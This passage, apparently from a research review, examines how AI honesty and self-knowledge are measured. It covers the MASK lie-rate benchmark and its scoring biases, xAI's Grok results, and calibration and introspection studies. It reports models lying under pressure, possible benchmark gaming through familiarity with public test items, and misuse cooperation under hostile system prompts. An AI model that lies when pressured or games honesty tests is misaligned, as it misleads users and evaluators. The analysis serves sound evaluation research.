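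Leaving out the "neither" cases reduces the effect of size in the Qwen 2.5 family but doesn't remove it. The lie rate triples from the smallest to the largest model, while the share of lies among clear answers rises from 49% to 68%. Across all 32 models in the published results, the rank correlation between accuracy and the lie rate is 0.55. It falls only to 0.49 when lies are counted as a share of clear answers. The rate of honest answers barely correlates with accuracy (0.10). More accurate models gave honest answers about as often as less accurate ones, but they lied more often and less often evaded or had no belief.

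Ren and colleagues made their own correction by leaving out every item on which a model had no belief, while keeping the evasions. The correlation between honesty and compute remained negative but became weaker. They also tried a stricter score, running each pressure prompt ten times and counting the model as lying if it lied even once. With this score and the same correction, the correlation disappeared.

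The stricter score is also biased, because a model that answers erratically is more likely to contradict itself at least once in ten runs. Llama 3.2 1B's lie rate rises from 13% to 36% under this score, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rises from 27% to 42%. Both scores therefore depend on traits that are common in weak models but are not dishonesty. Having few beliefs lowers a model's lie rate on the ordinary score, and answering inconsistently raises it on the ten-run score.

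Leaving out items on which a model has no belief also means that each model is scored on different items. A small model mostly has beliefs about well-known facts, whereas a large one also has beliefs about obscure statistics, which may be easier to lie about. Ren and colleagues suggest that larger models lie about the additional facts they know more often than they refuse or answer honestly. If so, the added items could explain the trend even if large and small models treat the facts they all know in the same way. Comparing models only on items about which they all have a belief would test this.

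The evidence that a more accurate model is no more honest is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is less honest. Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 2 are within one point of each other in accuracy but have lie rates of 28%, 54% and 63%, so knowing facts is clearly statistically separate from lying about them here. However, Llama lies less because it more often avoids taking a position or has no consistent belief, and it gives honest answers about as rarely as DeepSeek-V3 does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the only model in the full results that gives honest answers much more often than the rest.

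### Newer models reverse the trend, or split it

The trend later appeared to reverse on the public leaderboard. In an informal analysis of the scores after the leaderboard had added models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, more capable models lied less. Honesty had a correlation of 0.52 with ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, and 0.47 with LiveBench, a mixed set of tasks. Its correlation with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, was only 0.15 (95% interval −0.21 to 0.50). Each comparison covered 24 to 28 models.

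The leaderboard also counts items on which a model has no belief as not lying. This favors weak models, so it is unlikely to have produced the positive trend. Evasion could have produced it if newer models avoid taking a position more often. The original analysis also measured capability by training compute, while this one used benchmark scores.

*Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of a 2026 replication, reports that the accuracy of seven newer models followed the original trend with training compute. Most of the models also fell on or below the original trend line for honesty. Two were much more honest than their estimated compute would predict, and they were also among the most accurate. The preview gives no figures. According to the preview, the compute used to train closed models is uncertain, and a different judge model could change the scores.

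Some developers have published MASK results themselves. xAI, which makes the Grok models, once made MASK a condition for release. A critical blog post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes the company's requirement that a model lie on fewer than half of the items. Soon afterwards, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied on 71.9% of them, according to the same post. The company argued that few people would use it as a general assistant.

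xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* report the later results. The Grok 2 figure comes from Ren and colleagues.

| Model | Lie rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63% | MASK |
| Grok 4 | 43% | MASK |
| Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | MASK |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | Modified MASK |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.67% | MASK-Rectified |

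The newest Grok models lie least, but the lie rate did not fall with every release. Grok 4.1 lied more than Grok 4, even though the two had similar scores on most of the biology, chemistry and computer security tests in the same card. A large change in capability therefore probably did not cause the increase.

The test also changed. MASK-Rectified doesn't count a statement as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. This is a reasonable correction, since an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying, but it means the 0.67% for Grok 4.5 can't be compared with any earlier figure. The Grok 4.20 card lists Grok 4's rate as 43%, the same as in the earlier card, although the newer card uses a modified version of MASK. If xAI copied the old figure, part of the fall to 27% could come from the modification. Even a single version can be hard to score correctly. xAI published its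 *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on August 12 and corrected the card's MASK result five days later.

Honesty training probably caused at least some of the improvement. While training Grok 4.20, xAI used a model to judge how serious any bad behavior was and reduced the reward accordingly. Some of this training took place in settings designed to provoke the behavior. xAI says that honesty training also lowered Grok 4.1's lie rate. That rate was still higher than Grok 4's, but the training may have reduced it from an even higher one. The card doesn't give a rate for Grok 4.1 without the training, so readers can't tell how much it helped.

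For Grok 4.20, xAI instead suggests that better instruction-following made the model more honest. This is puzzling because many MASK prompts apply pressure through instructions, so a more obedient model might lie more. Elsewhere in the same card, xAI reports that Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases when system prompts encouraged misuse, compared with 16% for Grok 4, and attributes the increase to better instruction-following. Obedience could therefore raise or lower a MASK score, depending on whether the model gives more weight to a general rule about honesty or to the instructions in the prompt.

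Familiarity with the benchmark is harder to rule out. The 1,000 public examples have been available since 2025, and a developer that requires a certain MASK score for release has a reason to improve it. A model can learn to recognize the typical MASK situation without becoming more honest elsewhere, even if nobody trains it on the exact prompts. Ren and colleagues kept 500 examples private to detect overfitting. A model that lies much less on the public examples than on the private ones has probably learned something about the test. Equal rates of lying would rule out memorized answers, but they wouldn't show that the model is honest in situations unlike those in MASK.

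It isn't yet possible to say which of these causes reversed the trend. To find out, a developer would have to give copies of one model different amounts of honesty training and score them all on the private examples with the same version of the test.

### Holding scale fixed

Correcting for scale with a partial correlation can leave very little of a strong relationship. Suppose the quality of self-reports has a correlation of 0.75 with task performance and 0.80 with scale, and task performance has a correlation of 0.90 with scale. The partial correlation between self-report and task performance is then:

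(0.75 − 0.90 × 0.80) / √[(1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.80²)] = 0.03 / 0.26 ≈ 0.11

Almost all of the original correlation of 0.75 disappears. Scale alone would have produced 0.72, and only the remaining 0.03 needs another explanation.

MASK's published figures allow a rough estimate of how honesty and accuracy are related when training compute is held constant. Across the 32 models in the full results, the correlation between honesty and accuracy is −0.55. Compute's correlations with accuracy (0.87) and honesty (−0.60) would by themselves produce a correlation of −0.52. The partial correlation controlling for compute is about −0.07, so accuracy and honesty would be nearly unrelated among models trained with equal compute. But the correlations with compute cover only 27 models, and the estimate is very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the correlation between honesty and accuracy were −0.65,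 the partial correlation would be about −0.3.

Any such estimate is imprecise when it comes from few models. With 27 independent models, a partial correlation of 0.11 has a 95% interval from about −0.3 to +0.5, which is compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. Wang and colleagues calculated that with 18 models they had a good chance of detecting only correlations of at least 0.62.

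Even a sample of 27 models provides less evidence than 27 independent models would, because models from the same developer share training data and methods. Of the 32 models in MASK's full results, 21 are Llama or Qwen models. In the agent-safety comparison, removing a single developer moved the near-zero correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on which one was removed. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing models within each family, but most families have only a few members.

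Noise in the measure of scale creates a false link between task performance and self-report after controlling for scale. Suppose scale correlates at 0.90 with task performance and 0.80 with self-report, and fully explains the link between them, so the true partial correlation is zero. If the researcher's estimate of scale correlates at only 0.90 with actual scale, the measured correlations fall to 0.81 and 0.72. The partial correlation then comes out at 0.34, entirely because of the error in measuring scale. Estimates of compute for closed models are probably at least this noisy. Noise in the honesty or task scores usually hides a real link instead.

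No formula can separate the effect of scale from the effect of training methods that improve along with it. The companies that can afford the largest training runs also tend to have the most people working on honesty. If that work makes their models lie less, honesty will correlate with compute even if scale itself has no effect. Holding compute fixed may then remove the effect of honesty training along with the effect of scale.

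Wang and colleagues compared agent-safety results for models from seven developers, adjusting for MMLU and GPQA scores. The developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in how well models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). MMLU and GPQA may miss some kinds of capability, such as skill with tools, so training practices may not fully explain these differences. Still, the results suggest that models of similar general capability can behave very differently, partly because of who trained them.

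### Lying about facts and misreporting one's own reasoning

MASK can detect a lie because researchers can also ask the model what it believes when it has no reason to lie. They have no equivalent check on a model's reasoning, because its explanation of an answer is itself a self-report and may be wrong even in a neutral setting. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to save the women in one dilemma and cited a principle about not taking action. It might have cited the same principle every time it was asked, even in neutral settings, and a test built like MASK would then record a consistent belief and no lie.

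A good MASK score is evidence that a model tends to state its beliefs even when it has a reason not to, but only for facts it has already learned. Such a model may also be more open about its reasoning, if it has information about that reasoning and can put it into words. But honesty about facts such as the poverty rate does not give a model access to the causes of its own answers, so a model that never lied on MASK could still give a sincere but false explanation of how it reached a diagnosis.

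Two smaller experiments by Ren and colleagues come closer to self-report. In one, they followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question designed to remove the pressure, and asked whether it had lied. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or been honest. GPT-4o was reporting on its own conduct, but this didn't require much introspection, because the earlier answer was still in the conversation. Any reader who knew the facts could have made the same judgment.

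In the other experiment, the researchers asked models about their preferences among many outcomes, including honest acts, such as returning a lost wallet, and dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. Models that put more value on the honest acts lied less on MASK. The correlation was −0.52 when items on which the model had no belief were included, and stronger when they were excluded. The values these models expressed therefore predicted their behavior to some extent. The analysis didn't control for capability, and it left out models whose preferences were too inconsistent to measure.

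Researchers could test whether honesty about facts goes with honesty about reasoning by running both kinds of test on the same models. The figures available so far give little reason to assume that it does. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on fewer MASK items than DeepSeek-R1 (27% against 43%), but in the hint experiments by Chen, Benton and colleagues, it also admitted less often that hints had influenced its answers. This comparison covers only two models, so it can't establish a trend.

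## Confidence reports with task accuracy taken into account

A model's reported confidence is easier to check than its account of its own reasoning. If a model reports 90% confidence in an answer, researchers can look the answer up. After a few thousand questions, they can see whether the model is right more often when it reports higher confidence, without needing to know how it reached any of the answers.

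Psychologists have long collected confidence ratings from people and have developed ways to avoid mistaking skill at a task for self-knowledge. They separate task performance from metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a subject's confidence ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have no equally developed method for explanations.

### Scores that reward always being sure

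Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and always says yes when asked if it knows the answer. Those yeses are correct 80% of the time, so the model would score 80% on a test of self-knowledge despite giving the same reply for every question.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put trivia questions to several models and asked in a separate conversation whether each model knew the answer. All three proprietary models would have done better by always saying yes, because their agreement would then have equalled their accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash had the best agreement of the three, with reports that matched its results on 90.7% of the questions, but it answered 92.7% correctly. GPT-5.2 had 84.7% agreement and 85.2% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 81.9% and 93.2%.

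Calibration has a similar weakness. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) contrasts it with a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. This second model is worse calibrated but far more useful. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a subject reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. The subject is hugely overconfident, but its ratings separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

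### Measuring what confidence adds

Take a model that answers 100 questions and rates its confidence in each answer as high or low:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 72 | 8 |
| 20 wrong answers | 6 | 14 |

The most common measure of metacognitive sensitivity is AUROC2, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here the right answer has higher confidence in 63% of pairs (0.9 × 0.7) and the two tie in 34%, so AUROC2 is 0.63 + 0.17 = 0.80. A model that always gives the same rating scores 0.5, however accurate it is.

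Normalized metacognitive information instead measures how much uncertainty the ratings remove:

normalized information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing its confidence rating. With 80% of answers right, it is 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit if an answer had an even chance of being right. Among the 78 high-confidence answers, 72 are right, which leaves 0.39 bits. Among the 22 low-confidence answers, only 8 are right, which leaves 0.95 bits. The weighted average is 0.51 bits, so the ratings remove 0.21 of the original 0.72 bits, or 29%.

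Both measures expose a model that is always sure, but neither one fully corrects for how easy the task was.

### Correcting for an easy task

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on perception, offers a correction for tasks with two possible answers. In one of Servajean and Servajean's tasks, a model reads a sentence and says whether a "the" has gone missing. Suppose it flags 84% of the sentences that lost a word (the hit rate) and 16% of those that didn't (the false-alarm rate). Its skill at the task is

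d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Here d' is 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 2. A model that becomes quicker to flag sentences of both kinds raises both rates, so its d' need not change. This is useful because such biases are easy to shift. In most of their tests, Servajean and Servajean could make a model avoid one answer just by writing in the prompt that getting it wrong would be risky.

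The theory assumes that each sentence gives the model a noisy piece of evidence. The model answers according to which side of a cutoff the evidence falls on, and an ideal observer is more confident the further the evidence lies from the cutoff. Even an ideal observer's AUROC2 depends on how good it is at the task (calculated here for an observer with no bias toward either answer):

| d' | Accuracy | AUROC2 of an ideal observer |
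|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.90 |

A more skilled model can get a higher AUROC2 without being any better at using what it knows about its own answers. When a task is easy for a model, most of its right answers rest on strong evidence, so its few errors are easier to identify. On a hard task, right and wrong answers both tend to rest on weak evidence, and even an ideal observer can't tell them apart well.

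Meta-d' removes this advantage. It is the d' that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that the real subject gave. Suppose a model has a d' of 2, but its ratings separate right from wrong only as well as those of an ideal observer with a d' of 1. Its meta-d' is then 1, and the ratio meta-d'/d' is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings use all the information behind the answers. (The real calculation fits the whole pattern of ratings and not just AUROC2.)

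Servajean and Servajean measured all of these for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium, using 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" was missing, and they rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

| Task | Model | d' | AUROC2 | meta-d'/d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
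| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

DeepSeek's ratio stays close to 0.70 across the tasks, so its confidence reflected about the same share of the available information each time. Its AUROC2 falls from 0.80 to 0.57 because less information was available when the task was hard. The drop is not evidence of worse self-knowledge. Across the nine rows, AUROC2 and d' have a rank correlation of 0.9. AUROC2 and the ratio can also rank results in opposite orders. For example, DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC2 than Mistral on the second but a lower ratio.

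The first task is the best evidence here that self-report can vary separately from skill. The three models were equally good at it, yet DeepSeek's ratio was clearly lower than the other two models' ratios. On the second task, DeepSeek was the most skilled and again had the lowest ratio. On the third, GPT-5 was more than twice as good as the others by d' and also had the highest ratio, but its lead in the ratio was small enough that Servajean and Servajean call it inconclusive in practical terms.

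These comparisons match the models on one task, not on general capability. GPT-5 also reasoned before answering, while DeepSeek ran with reasoning turned off, which may partly explain DeepSeek's lower ratio. The correction is also imperfect, since psychologists have recently challenged the assumption that the ratio is completely independent of skill. Mistral's ratio fell from 0.90 on one task to 0.69 on another, so a single ratio can't describe a model's self-knowledge across tasks.

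### Why meta-d' needs a two-choice task

Researchers can calculate d' only when the model decides between two kinds of item, such as complete sentences and sentences with a missing word. A question like "Which city does David Soul come from?" doesn't involve that kind of decision. The model always gives an answer, which is either right or wrong.

Some researchers work around this by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of item. Cacioli objects that d' and meta-d' then both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio ends up near 1 whatever the model's self-knowledge. When Cacioli calculated the ratio this way, it ranked the models almost exactly by how much more their confidence scores varied for wrong answers than for right ones (a correlation of 0.95). Servajean and Servajean are more tolerant of this workaround but agree that it can break the theory's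 assumptions.

For open questions, Cacioli therefore uses normalized metacognitive information, which needs no assumptions about bell curves or cutoffs. It corrects for less than meta-d' does, because it allows for the share of right answers but not for how hard the wrong ones are to spot. A very accurate model's remaining errors may all be near misses, which could be hard for any model to recognize. The correction for accuracy is also only approximate. If the model in the worked example were 95% accurate but still gave high confidence to the same proportions of right and wrong answers, its score would fall from 29% to 24%.

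### Four small models and a corrected result

Cacioli tested Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. Each model answered 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 questions from Natural Questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word. Cacioli measured a model's confidence as the average log-probability it gave to the words of its answer.

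The second version of the paper reported that, on both sets of questions, the more accurate a model was, the less its confidence indicated which answers were right. The two rankings were exact opposites (a correlation of −1.00). If this result had held up, it would have been strong evidence against the idea that self-knowledge comes with capability.

It came largely from a scoring error. The program that marked the answers often rejected a correct answer inside a longer sentence, and some models wrote longer sentences than others. When Cacioli compared it with 1,200 human judgments, it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The third version, dated July 30, 2026, uses a better scorer. These are the results on TriviaQA before and after the correction, at a temperature of 1:

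| Model | Accuracy, version 2 | Accuracy, version 3 | Uncertainty removed, version 2 | Uncertainty removed, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 29% | 30% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.7% | 56.0% | 33% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 28% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.0% | 62.7% | 14% | 15% |

Mistral accounts for most of the change. It had looked like the least accurate model and the one with the most informative confidence, but it now ranks third of the four on both measures. The old scorer mostly rejected long answers, which probably inflated Mistral's information score. If length also affected the average log-probability, confidence was partly predicting the scorer's mistakes.

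With the corrected scores, the correlation between accuracy and information weakens to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappears on Natural Questions (0.00). Even −0.80 means very little with four models, because 4 of the 24 possible orderings would give a correlation at least that negative. Cacioli no longer claims an inverse relationship. In a further check of seven models, 18.4% of the answers the new scorer still rejected were correct, and this rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey from July 2026, still repeats Cacioli's earlier claim that AUROC2 and meta-d'/d' rank models in opposite orders. The current version of Cacioli's paper has dropped both that claim and the ratio it relied on.

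Confidence still removes about twice as much uncertainty in one model as in another (30% against 15% on TriviaQA), and accuracy doesn't predict which model's confidence will remove more. Cacioli writes that Gemma's confidence is the least informative on both sets of questions, but the paper's figures for Natural Questions put Mistral lower, at 9% against Gemma's 11%. Across subjects, all four models' confidence was least informative on science and technology, and Gemma's score ranged from 8% there to 28% on popular culture.

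Four models of similar size can't settle whether self-knowledge depends on capability in general, and all four are far weaker than current ones.

The temperature experiment varies accuracy within each model, so it does not rely on comparisons between models. Raising the temperature lowered accuracy in all four models, but in three of them the share of uncertainty removed varied by less than three percentage points between temperatures of 0.3 and 1. This is causal evidence that accuracy can change without changing how informative confidence is, but it is limited because random word choice makes a model state things it would otherwise have rejected, which is different from knowing less. In the base version of Llama 3, confidence became more informative as accuracy fell, as one would expect if the extra errors were improbable answers that were easy to detect from its log-probabilities.

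Cacioli also tested what happens if a model answers only the half of the questions on which it is most confident. Base Llama's accuracy rises by 26 points, instruct Llama's by 24 and Gemma's by 17. The four models rank in the same order by gain as by information score. Part of this agreement probably comes from differences in how much room each model had to improve, since instruct Llama achieves a slightly larger share of its maximum possible gain than base Llama does.

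### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Cacioli measures confidence by reading the log-probability from the model's output layer. The model never states how sure it is, so this isn't self-report in the sense used here. A token probability also depends on wording. If a model could equally well write "Paris" or "It's Paris", the probability is split between them even when the model is certain of the city. Cacioli therefore calls this a measure of fluency.

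Confidence can be measured from a model's token probabilities or from what the model states, and only stated confidence is a self-report. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the two measure different things and that models are mostly overconfident when they have to put their confidence into words. A gap between them isn't proof of dishonesty, because a model may have no way of turning its token probabilities into a number it can state.

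Stated confidence also depends on how the researcher asks for it. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six current models to answer exam, mathematics and common-misconception questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible ratings, and each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of the questions but answered only 79% of those correctly.

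A scale from 0 to 20 gave better results for all six models and for a seventh, older one, while their accuracy stayed about the same. GPT-5.2's ratio of meta-d' to d' rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 0.82 to 0.89. So researchers can improve a model's self-reports by changing only the rating scale, because some of what looks like poor self-knowledge is a habit of writing round numbers.

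Unusual scales made the confidence reports worse. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' answers stayed bunched near the top and their ratios fell to between 0.43 and 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave a number well outside the range 21% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.2. A test that uses an unusual scale therefore partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

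Dai and Wang calculate d' from confidence and correctness, so their ratios have the flaw that Cacioli describes. Their AUROC figures don't depend on that calculation, but they don't correct for task difficulty.

### Whether larger models judge themselves better

In the best-known study of this question, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions and better at judging whether their own answers were true. They asked the models to judge their answers but measured confidence as the probability of a reply such as "True", so their measure falls between a self-report and a token probability. Larger models also answered more questions correctly, and the trend alone can't show whether self-knowledge improved separately from accuracy.

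Newer comparisons within model families mostly fit this trend and have the same problem. In Dai and Wang's study, Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.82 and Qwen3-30B had 0.74, but the larger model was also right more often (79% against 68%). The two Llama 4 models show a smaller difference in the same direction.

Park and colleagues applied d' to the models' claims about what they knew. The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that a model said it knew, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions that it said it knew. In the worked example, these would be 90% and 30%, which gives a d' of 1.81. Using d' removes the advantage of always saying yes, but it doesn't correct for task accuracy.

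| Model, before extra training | Accuracy | d' of its claims to know |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36% | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50% | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 47% | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.95 |

In the Qwen family the score rises with size, even though the 3B model was less accurate than the 1.5B one. Outside that family, accuracy is a poor guide to the score. Llama 3.2 3B answered slightly more questions correctly than Qwen 2.5 7B but was much worse at saying which ones. Gemini 3 Flash was far more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B but barely better at saying which questions it got right. Gemini and Claude were almost equally accurate, but Claude's claims were more informative. Claude also claimed to know much less, and it was right on 82% of the questions it said it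 didn't know.

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had five GPT models decide from invented case descriptions whether each patient's memory problems came from Alzheimer's disease or depression. The study found no steady improvement with newer or nominally stronger models.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors in 108 trials | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
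| GPT-5 nano | 71% | 31 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 94% | 6 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 4 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 6 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0 | none |

GPT-4.1 mini was more accurate than GPT-4.1 nano and had a lower AUROC2, but the two models made only ten errors in total (calculated here from their accuracies). Each case also appeared under three different prompts, so the errors may come from fewer than ten cases. This is too little evidence to rank the models. GPT-5.5 has no AUROC2 because the score compares confidence on correct and incorrect answers, and it made no errors. Strong models therefore need harder questions, or this test will have the same vanishing signal problem as the tests that depend on misleading hints.

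The study's results for a single model, GPT-4.1 nano, are more informative. Its average confidence was 78%, which was lower than its overall accuracy. But on moderately clear Alzheimer's cases that also had signs of depression, it was right only 44% of the time and still reported 73% confidence. A doctor who relied on the overall figures would be most misled on the cases where a second opinion is most useful.

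No study here tests a range of model sizes with a correction for task skill that clearly works. Servajean and Servajean's correction suits their tasks, but they compared only three models. Researchers could run the same tasks on one model family and adjust the difficulty until every size had the same d', as other studies match models on rules they already apply correctly. If the larger models' confidence were still more informative, greater skill at the task would not explain the difference.

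### Confidence and the quality of explanations

Stated confidence may also reflect something other than whether the answer is right. Mayne and colleagues asked the 18 models to label their confidence as high, medium or low, and compared the labels with how much each explanation helped other models predict the next answer.

| Stated confidence | Gain in prediction from the explanation | Share of answers that were correct |
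|---|---|---|
| High | 11.9 points | 57% |
| Medium | 10.2 points | 58% |
| Low | 4.5 points | 68% |

The models were right most often when they reported low confidence, so these labels were useless or slightly misleading as a guide to accuracy, though models chose "low" only about 2% of the time. But explanations given with high confidence were more useful for predicting what the model would do next. Every proprietary model tested showed a difference between high and medium confidence, and in some it was large. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gain from explanations was 16.8 points at high confidence and 8.9 at medium. The smaller open models showed no consistent pattern.

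A model's confidence may reflect how settled its own judgment is, even when that judgment is wrong. It would then be a fairly accurate report about the model but a bad one about the patient or employee in question. A less interesting explanation is that some cases are clear-cut. In these, the model has no tendency toward the other answer, gives a simple reason and applies it again to the next case, so its confidence and its explanation both look good without being linked. The predictions made without explanations slightly favor this second explanation, because they were also less accurate when the model reported low confidence (59%, against 67% at high). To separate the two, researchers could compare high- and low-confidence explanations only on cases where the model's next answer was equally predictable without them.

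## Self-reports compared with what an outside observer could say

Anyone who understands the guitar example can name "silently" as the word that changed the answer, so a model that names it has not shown much self-knowledge. Researchers can test for self-knowledge by giving the same task to an outsider, usually another language model, and comparing the two descriptions. They are looking for privileged access, which is information about a model that the model can use and an outside observer of its behavior cannot.

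A fair comparison needs an outside observer that has seen as much of the model's behavior as the model has and is at least as capable. If the observer describes the model equally well, general capability is enough to explain the self-report, however honest the report is. If the model describes itself better, it must be drawing on something other than capability. A tie is harder to interpret than a win for the model, because the model may have private information that it didn't use or had no reason to use in the test.

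### Training one model to predict another

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran the best-known test of this kind. They recorded a model's responses to a set of prompts, then finetuned it to answer questions about those responses, such as what the second character would be, without producing them. They finetuned a second model on the same facts about the first, and had both predict how the first would respond to new prompts.

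| Model making the prediction | Accuracy on Llama 70B | Accuracy on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model was the best predictor of itself, and GPT-4o trailed Llama by almost 17 points at predicting Llama. If capability decided these scores, the stronger model would come first in both columns. After the researchers deliberately changed the models' behavior with further training, the models still predicted themselves well, so they weren't just repeating a fixed description of themselves.

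Both models were still wrong about themselves more than half the time, and the advantage was limited to simple properties of short answers. On sycophancy, the scores were 74.5% and 76.5%, so the model had no advantage in predicting itself. The models also failed to predict properties of long outputs.

A model can do well on this test without examining its own workings. It can start computing its answer to the imagined prompt and report that answer's second character, a possibility that Binder and colleagues accept. This is a modest kind of privileged access, since an outsider can't run the model's computation. It would also explain why models fail on long outputs, which they can't work out without writing them. But a model can predict its answer this way without being able to explain why it gives that answer, and most of the self-reports people care about are explanations of that kind.

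### Introspect-Bench and the uninformed observer

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for a similar advantage in models that nobody had trained for the purpose. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- predict a given word of one's own answer, up to the tenth, without writing anything first
- predict which side of a moral dilemma one will take after reasoning about it
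- work out which of five versions of a question led to an answer one gave
- write indirect clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the model then has to guess

On average, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did (p = 0.021). But unlike the second model in *Looking Inward*, these other models had not been trained on the behavior they were predicting. Without that training, a model can do little better than predict the answer it would give itself. The researchers also chose tasks on which different models give different answers, so that guess was likely to be wrong. The result therefore shows that a model's answers are a better guide to its own behavior than another model's answers are, which would be true with or without privileged access.

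On the benchmark's moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions of what it would decide after reasoning were much closer to its eventual decisions than its snap answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that models have hidden access to their later decisions. But they also found a mechanism in the open model Qwen3-32B that suggests a simpler explanation. When they asked the model to predict itself, its attention spread more evenly over the prompt, and copying this pattern into an ordinary run reproduced 23.9% of the shift in its answer. They think the wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, asking for a prediction may just have made the model think a little harder, and asking it to answer carefully might have worked equally well.

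They also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer 500 questions with arbitrary words, and found that it could then predict the first word of its answer, even though it had not been trained on questions about itself. But each request for a prediction presumably had to include the original prompt, and a model that has learned to link that prompt to a word can give the word whether it is asked to answer the prompt or to predict its answer.

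### Observers that are nearly the same model

An outside observer with complete information about a model's past behavior can still be at a disadvantage because it works differently from the model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) raises this objection to the experiment with Llama and GPT-4o. Two models trained on different data have different habits, and each may learn its own more easily, so a near-copy of the model would be a better outside observer.

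They tested this with grammar, where researchers can measure what a model has learned without asking it. A model assigns a probability to any string of words, so the difference in log-probability between "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps" shows which sentence it favors and by how much. The researchers also used eight prompts to ask each model which sentence was better, and measured how strongly it favored one reply.

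They then correlated model A's answers to the prompts with model B's probabilities, for every pairing of 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, including each model with itself. In simplified form, they fitted

r(A's answers, B's probabilities) = a + b · similarity(A, B) + c · same

where "same" is 1 if A and B are one model and 0 otherwise. A model is always most similar to itself, so a high correlation within a model proves nothing by itself. Privileged access would appear as a positive c, an advantage beyond what similarity predicts.

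A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a closely related model. This held for versions of OLMo 2 that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training, for a model and its base or instruction-tuned version, and for other members of the same family. Only comparisons with unrelated models showed a significant difference. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, led to the same conclusion.

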